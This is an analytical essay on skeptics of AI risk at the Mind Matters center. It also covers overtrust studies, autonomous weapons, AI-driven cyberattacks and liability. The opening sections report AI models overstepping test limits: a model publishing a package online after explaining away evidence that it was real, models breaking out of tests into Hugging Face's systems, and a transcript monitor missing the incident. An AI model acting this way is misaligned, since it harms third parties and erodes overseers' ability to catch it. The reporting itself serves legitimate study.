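But in September Anthropic also took back its July verdict and said that the models had shown two faults of their own, recklessness and biased reasoning. By biased reasoning it meant reading the evidence in whatever way allowed the task to continue. Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then persuaded itself that everything was simulated, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. Researchers reran the model from points in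 the transcript with edited evidence. Stronger hints that the internet was real barely changed its behavior, and it stopped only when the proof was unambiguous.

In a later simulated exercise, where the only solution lay outside the limits the researchers had stated, Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful roughly 80% of the time. Marks's 2017 claim that "computers do what they're told to do" describes this result poorly.

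Misconfiguration doesn't explain every case either. The UK's AI Security Institute deliberately turned on internet access when it tested Mythos 5. The model went beyond what the test allowed in 9 of 43 runs, with effects on real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). OpenAI's models had no open internet connection when they broke out of a test that summer. Anthropic says they exploited a previously unknown software flaw and then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

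Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), from the end of August, blames people as well as models, listing a failure of operational security alongside the two faults in the models. That seems right, and it doesn't require Mythos 5 to be conscious. But it complicates the comparison with HAL, whose programmer could have added the missing priority. No one at Anthropic wrote an instruction to explain away evidence. The habit emerged in training, and the company could not find a single root cause for it. Marks expected people to make a machine's moral judgments "beforehand in the computer program", but the developers of a language model can only influence those judgments through training and then test whether it worked.

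The incidents are mixed evidence on whether people can correct such errors in time. PyPI's security systems removed the package in less than an hour. In the simulated exercise, two newer models did serious harm only about 30% of the time, so retraining seems to help. But the two organizations that Anthropic had reached by July had not noticed the intrusions, and Anthropic did not discover a January break-in until August or later. One of its monitoring programs, which reviews transcripts after the fact, would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident. It flagged about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat nothing as real. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about half. People had months to catch up because these models did limited damage and weren't trying to hide it. Russell worries about systems that would do greater damage and try to hide it.

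### How the center treats people who warn

In a harsh reply to Dvorsky, Marks writes that before imagining a superintelligence, one must imagine that Dvorsky "knows what he is talking about". He says that anyone who warns of civilization's extinction by AI deserves flak, as someone arguing for a flat earth would. He also compares futurists to Old Testament prophets, who could be stoned for prophesying incorrectly, though he exempts his colleague George Gilder, who foresaw the cell phone.

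Besides insults, he offers Penrose's argument, Searle's Chinese Room and the Lovelace test, but these all concern whether a machine can think or create. He never applies his own diagnosis of HAL to Dvorsky's scenario.

The 2018 Mind Matters article treats Bostrom similarly. It cites his report that about half of AI specialists expected human-level machine intelligence by 2040, and counts him among the "AI prophets". Its main objection, that human-level intelligence is tied to consciousness and nobody knows what consciousness is, has substance. But the article doesn't address Bostrom's principle about intelligence and goals, which doesn't mention consciousness.

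Mind Matters' short 2025 item *At tech mag* is mostly about motives. It summarizes an essay in *MIT Technology Review* by Will Douglas Heaven, who thinks belief in AGI resembles a conspiracy theory, and adds that "fame and fortune lie in spinning the tale that terrifies". Heaven, however, called it a conspiracy theory, and not just a sales pitch, because the believers are sincere and ignore evidence against their belief. People can profit from a sincere belief, so accusing them of cynicism requires separate evidence.

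The main exception is a four-part review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. The reviewer, Brendan Dixon, is a software architect and a fellow of the center. The first part, Mind Matters' *Fearing the Terminator, Missing the Obvious* (2025), covers how the two men came to their view. By the last part, Mind Matters' *The Real Threat AI Poses to Us Is Created by Widespread Abuse* (2025), Dixon accepts that they believe it. Soares has stopped saving for retirement because he doesn't expect the world to be around. Dixon calls them "blinded by faith" and advises Soares to start saving again.

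Dixon also disputes their argument, contending in Mind Matters' *Can an AI Really Develop a Mind of Its Own?* (2025) that a machine could not develop a mind with its own goals and desires, even if the human mind is purely material. Yudkowsky and Soares's case does not require such a mind, because they define superintelligence by how well a system predicts and steers events, whether or not it is conscious, as *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, another semi-outsider review* explains. A system could steer events toward a goal that came from its training, and Mythos 5 did this on a modest scale when it got around PyPI's registration rules.

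Two of Dixon's remarks help the case for the warnings. He says that text generators don't capture meaning, only relationships that approximate it "well enough to be useful", according to Mind Matters' summary of the second part. Such an approximation may also be good enough to do harm. He also insists that AI is only a tool, but grants that people cannot determine precisely which values inside a neural network led to a given result, which makes the tool hard to repair.

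The charge of self-interest fits some people who issue warnings. In March 2023, Musk signed a public letter asking AI companies to pause for six months and registered his own AI company. Hubinger spoke up weeks before Anthropic was due to go public at a valuation of up to $2 trillion, and Axios reports that many people saw his remarks as either a blunder or "fear marketing".

The charge of hype fits others badly. Hubinger was backing Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, left Google in 2023 so he could discuss the dangers of AI without considering the effect on the company, according to Fortune (2023). He has put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 10% to 20%. Alan Turing, whose theorem Marks relies on, had no product to promote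 when he worried, in the early days of computing, that machines might come to think more intelligently than we do.

Skeptics have interests too. A company that wants to avoid regulation gains if the public thinks extinction is science fiction. Logan and Braga's *AI and the Singularity* (2020) reprints Seth Baum's 2018 paper *Superintelligence Skepticism as a Political Tool* beside essays by skeptics and believers. Marks has a book to sell with a subtitle about things AI will never do, and many Mind Matters articles end with a request for donations that invokes human exceptionalism. These interests don't make Marks wrong about computers, just as Anthropic's share sale doesn't make Hubinger wrong about extinction.

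## The risks the center considers real: misuse and overtrust

The center's writers take some dangers of AI seriously. Gary Smith worries most that people trust it too much, and Robert Marks worries about hostile governments. Marks told Fox News that the biggest threats include the US military falling behind other countries, along with political bias in chatbots. ChatGPT had refused to write him a positive poem about Donald Trump but then wrote a negative one.

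### Smith's case against trusting computers

Smith argues in *The AI Delusion* (2018) that computers are not smarter than people, and that the danger comes from people thinking they are. He repeated the argument in January 2026 in Mind Matters' *Computer Intelligence Versus Human Intelligence*. Any large collection of data contains some coincidental patterns. A program that cannot recognize them as coincidences does harm when someone lets it decide on a loan, a job application or a diagnosis.

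Smith demonstrates this with a made-up study in Mind Matters' *Computers’ Stupidity Makes Them Dangerous*. He invented 1,000 people, half of whom had suffered heart attacks, and used a random number generator to fill in what each person spent in 100 categories. Although the spending was random, the people without heart attacks had spent more on small appliances and household paper products. A person would dismiss the idea that paper towels prevent heart attacks as ridiculous, but a program would not. If the program were a "black box" that gave only its conclusion, nobody would be able to see and reject the reasoning behind it.

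Results like this are almost inevitable. Researchers commonly take a pattern seriously if chance alone would produce it less than one time in 20. By that standard, about five of 100 random categories will seem linked to heart attacks, and the chance that none will is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%.

But a program can reject most coincidences without understanding them. It can test its five candidates on another 1,000 people, and about 77% of the time all five will fail. Smith also describes a company that tried several background colors for its web page in nearly 100 countries, changed the British page from blue to teal, and saw sales fall. With so many comparisons, some color was bound to win somewhere by luck. A second trial in Britain would probably have exposed the mistake.

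*The Case for Killer Robots* (Marks, 2020), a position paper of the center, gives a better example of Smith's point. A neural network meant to tell wolves from dogs had learned to detect snow, because the photos of wolves had snow in them. More photos of the same kind would only have confirmed the rule. The pattern in the photos was real, but the rule would fail on a wolf standing in grass.

Smith also relies heavily on people's ability to spot nonsense. City Journal noted in its review of his book that many coincidences look less silly than the paper towels. A medical database might link a treatment to recovery by chance, and researchers impressed by the amount of data may believe it. Smith's claim that people trust computers too readily still holds up, though his claim that computers can't recognize nonsense looks weaker now that language models can usually reject the paper-towel theory.

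His 2026 article supports the claim about trust with the example of ELIZA, a chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at MIT in the 1960s. It imitated a psychotherapist, often by repeating the user's words and asking a follow-up question. Users knew it was a program, but many told it their secrets, and some psychiatrists wanted to use it with patients.

### How readily people follow bad advice

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* In their first experiment, 123 students answered 30 two-choice questions about science, logic and probability, and got about half right. Each student then discussed five of the questions with an advisor, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which was told to argue for a particular answer and was allowed to lie. The students had read a warning that the advisor might be wrong and that they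 should think critically.

In the first four conversations, the advisor was always right, right half the time, or always wrong, depending on the student's group. Students learned the correct answer after each conversation. In the fifth, the advisor always disputed the student's answer to a question the student had felt unsure about. Students switched to the advisor's answer 95% of the time if it had always been right, 80% if it had been right half the time, and 61% if it had always been wrong. Because they were so unsure, they would have switched about 40% of the time by chance alone.

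In later experiments the researchers withheld the correct answers from some participants. They followed an always-wrong advisor 48% of the time and an always-right one 38% of the time, so they had not learned which to trust. In another experiment, people followed AI advisors 83% of the time and human advisors 65%. The rates in the first experiment are probably higher than in everyday life, since the AI was trying to persuade people who were close to guessing. In the comparison with human advisors, though, the last question was one people had felt confident about. The results support Smith, especially because so many people in the first experiment followed an advisor they had just seen fail four times.

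Explaining an AI system's outputs may help less than Smith's example suggests. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that studies conflict on whether explanations change how much people rely on AI. Results have been better when users are told how uncertain the system is.

Smith's thesis can still hold as AI becomes more reliable. More trust is then justified, but a good record also makes the remaining errors harder to catch. In the first experiment, when the advisor argued for a false answer in the fifth conversation, 96% of students accepted it after a perfect record and 71% after a mixed one. The groups were small (24 and 21 people), so the exact figures are uncertain.

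If those rates held more widely, users would accept 71% of the errors from a program that is wrong in 10 cases out of 100, so about seven errors would get through. They would accept 96% of the errors from a better program that is wrong in one case out of 100, so about one would get through. The better program is safer as long as people use it for the same decisions. They probably won't, because nobody would let a program that fails one time in 10 run a power grid, but someone might give that job to one that hardly ever fails.

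### Killer robots

Marks's main work on misuse, *The Case for Killer Robots*, argues that the United States must develop weapons that use AI to kill, including some that choose targets without a person's approval. He says that China, Russia and Iran are pursuing military AI and that no treaty will stop them. He also argues that superior weapons win wars and can prevent them by frightening an enemy. His examples include the atomic bomb, which he credits with saving the life of his uncle, a paratrooper who was training for the invasion of Japan.

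Mind Matters' *Book at a Glance* (2020) lists 30 countries, the UN secretary-general and 4,500 AI experts among those who want a ban instead. The best-known argument for a ban is *Slaughterbots*, a 2017 short film that ends with an appeal by Stuart Russell. In the film, swarms of cookie-sized drones identify people by their faces and shoot them in the head.

In his reply, Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018), Marks agreed that such drones were feasible but said the solution was better defenses. He relied on Paul Scharre, who had helped write the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. Scharre thought the film wrongly assumed that governments would mass-produce the drones for mass killing and that nobody could defend against them, when even chicken wire would stop them. Marks called the film's producers "untutored Chicken Littles". By then Russell and three colleagues had answered Scharre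 point by point, and in CNAS's *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* (2018), Scharre had thanked them for a thoughtful article. Marks quoted only Scharre's original criticism.

The Future of Life Institute (2021) wants a new, legally binding treaty on such weapons. Marks replies that treaties are "only of use among the honorable". But he also notes that a treaty bans chemical weapons and that the major powers have not used them against each other since the First World War. A similar treaty could discourage those powers from mass-producing killer drones. It would do much less to stop a terrorist with a hobby drone, and Scharre thinks nothing can keep that technology out of terrorists' hands.

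Marks takes the risks of his own proposal seriously. He wants a person to supervise lethal AI whenever possible, but he says some weapons will have to act alone, because an enemy can jam their communications or because two swarms of drones may fight in milliseconds. He also warns that programmers can't foresee everything. German submarines in the Second World War fired torpedoes that steered toward engine noise, and a torpedo could turn back and sink the submarine that launched it. Until engineers fixed the design, crews had to switch off their engines after firing.

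Such surprises multiply as weapons become more complex. If a weapon's behavior depends on 10 yes-or-no conditions, there are 1,024 combinations to test. With 30 conditions, there are more than a billion. Marks therefore prefers weapons with narrow missions. He adds that engineers can test a self-driving car on ordinary roads but can rarely test a weapon in war. He also says an enemy will look for the situations the engineers missed.

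### Surveillance and cyberattacks

Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal and the data company Palantir, raised a different kind of misuse, surveillance, as a guest speaker at the center's COSM conference in November 2021. He said people worried about AGI while governments and companies were building "dumb" AI to watch every detail of their lives. NBC San Diego reported that he made the same argument in Miami, where he called surveillance AI a "communist totalitarian technology".

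Thiel would not say whether AGI was coming, but he doubted that it would be friendly if it came. According to Mind Matters' *Silicon Valley Insider*, he reasoned that human minds are a tiny subset of all possible minds, so programmers would have to find a friendly mind among an enormous number of possibilities, with the odds "massively against us". His view is much closer to Russell's than to Marks's. Thiel also said that any path to AGI would first bring constant surveillance, so for him worrying about surveillance was no reason to dismiss the danger of AGI.

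Criminal attacks are clearer evidence of misuse. On November 24, 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI (Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, 2026). The attackers took software that security testers use to probe their clients' defenses and combined it with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The weaknesses they exploited were not new, but AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent.

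This fits the center's view well, because people chose the targets and the goals. It also partly fits Marks's faith in countermeasures. Martin's earlier article *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) says that AI also helps defenders, and that the Linux project had fixed more than a thousand software flaws in a month. But the danger depends on how capable the machines are. In *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), the NCSC said that progress in the leading models changes the risk for every organization.

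### Making companies pay

Marks favors "a simple law" that would open AI companies to civil and criminal cases over more government regulation. In 2021 he wrote that the mistakes of Amazon's Alexa don't kill anyone. But by 2023 his examples of harmful AI included a report that Alexa had told a 10-year-old to touch a penny to the exposed prongs of a half-inserted plug.

Richard Stevens, a lawyer and fellow of the center, developed the proposal in Mind Matters' *Let's Apply Existing Laws to Regulate AI* (2023). Under strict liability, a victim has to show that a defective product caused the harm, but not that the company was careless. Stevens thinks this suits AI because companies can test their products, warn users and buy insurance, while users can do little to protect themselves. He also suggests that courts could treat AI as they treat a toxic waste plant, which can hurt its neighbors even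 if everyone acts reasonably. That comparison goes beyond misuse and overtrust, since it allows for serious harm when no one is at fault.

Courts have started to deal with such claims. De Vynck's *Who takes responsibility for AI?* describes a growing number of lawsuits against AI companies in the United States and abroad. Live Science's *AI companies don't want to be legally responsible for their chatbots* reports that a Munich court ruled that Google can be liable for false statements in its AI summaries, though the company can appeal.

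Liability gives companies a good reason to prevent ordinary harms, but a weaker one to prevent catastrophes. Suppose a company worth $10 billion releases a system with a 1% chance of doing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company can lose only what it is worth, so its own expected loss is $100 million. Insurance would help only up to the insurer's limit, and after an extinction nobody could sue. Stevens would also hold criminals rather than programmers responsible for most criminal misuse, but that does little good if the police can't find the criminals.

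### How people could lose control

Misuse and overtrust are causes of harm, and loss of control is an outcome that either could produce. Calling them the real danger instead of loss of control is like calling drunk driving, rather than collisions, the real danger on the roads. Smith is more careful, because he writes about the real danger "today". Bad automated decisions already hurt people, which is a good reason to work on overtrust now, but these harms are weak evidence about what more capable systems might do later.

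Overtrust could gradually lead to a loss of control. A company might let an AI system recommend decisions, then make them with a manager's approval, and finally make them alone because the manager never found anything to correct. Each step could be reasonable given the system's record. But by the end, the company might have nobody who could notice if the system pursued the wrong goal or who knew how to do the work without it.

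Noticing errors may not be enough either. Students in Jones and colleagues' first experiment could tell that the always-wrong advisor was unreliable, but not why. They rated honest error and deliberate deception almost equally as explanations, at 5.7 and 5.9 on a seven-point scale. Someone who mistakes deception for error may correct the individual answers and keep using the system.

People who misuse a program can also lose control of it. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that he meant to spread quietly across the internet. He misjudged how often it would copy itself, and it disabled thousands of computers. A capable AI agent might change its methods when administrators blocked it, which Morris's program could not do.

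Marks's argument for autonomous weapons points to another route. If one country stops requiring human approval so that its drones can react faster, its rivals have a reason to do the same. Each government could make that choice sensibly, for the reasons Marks gives, and together they could end up with weapons that fight too fast for anyone to stop.
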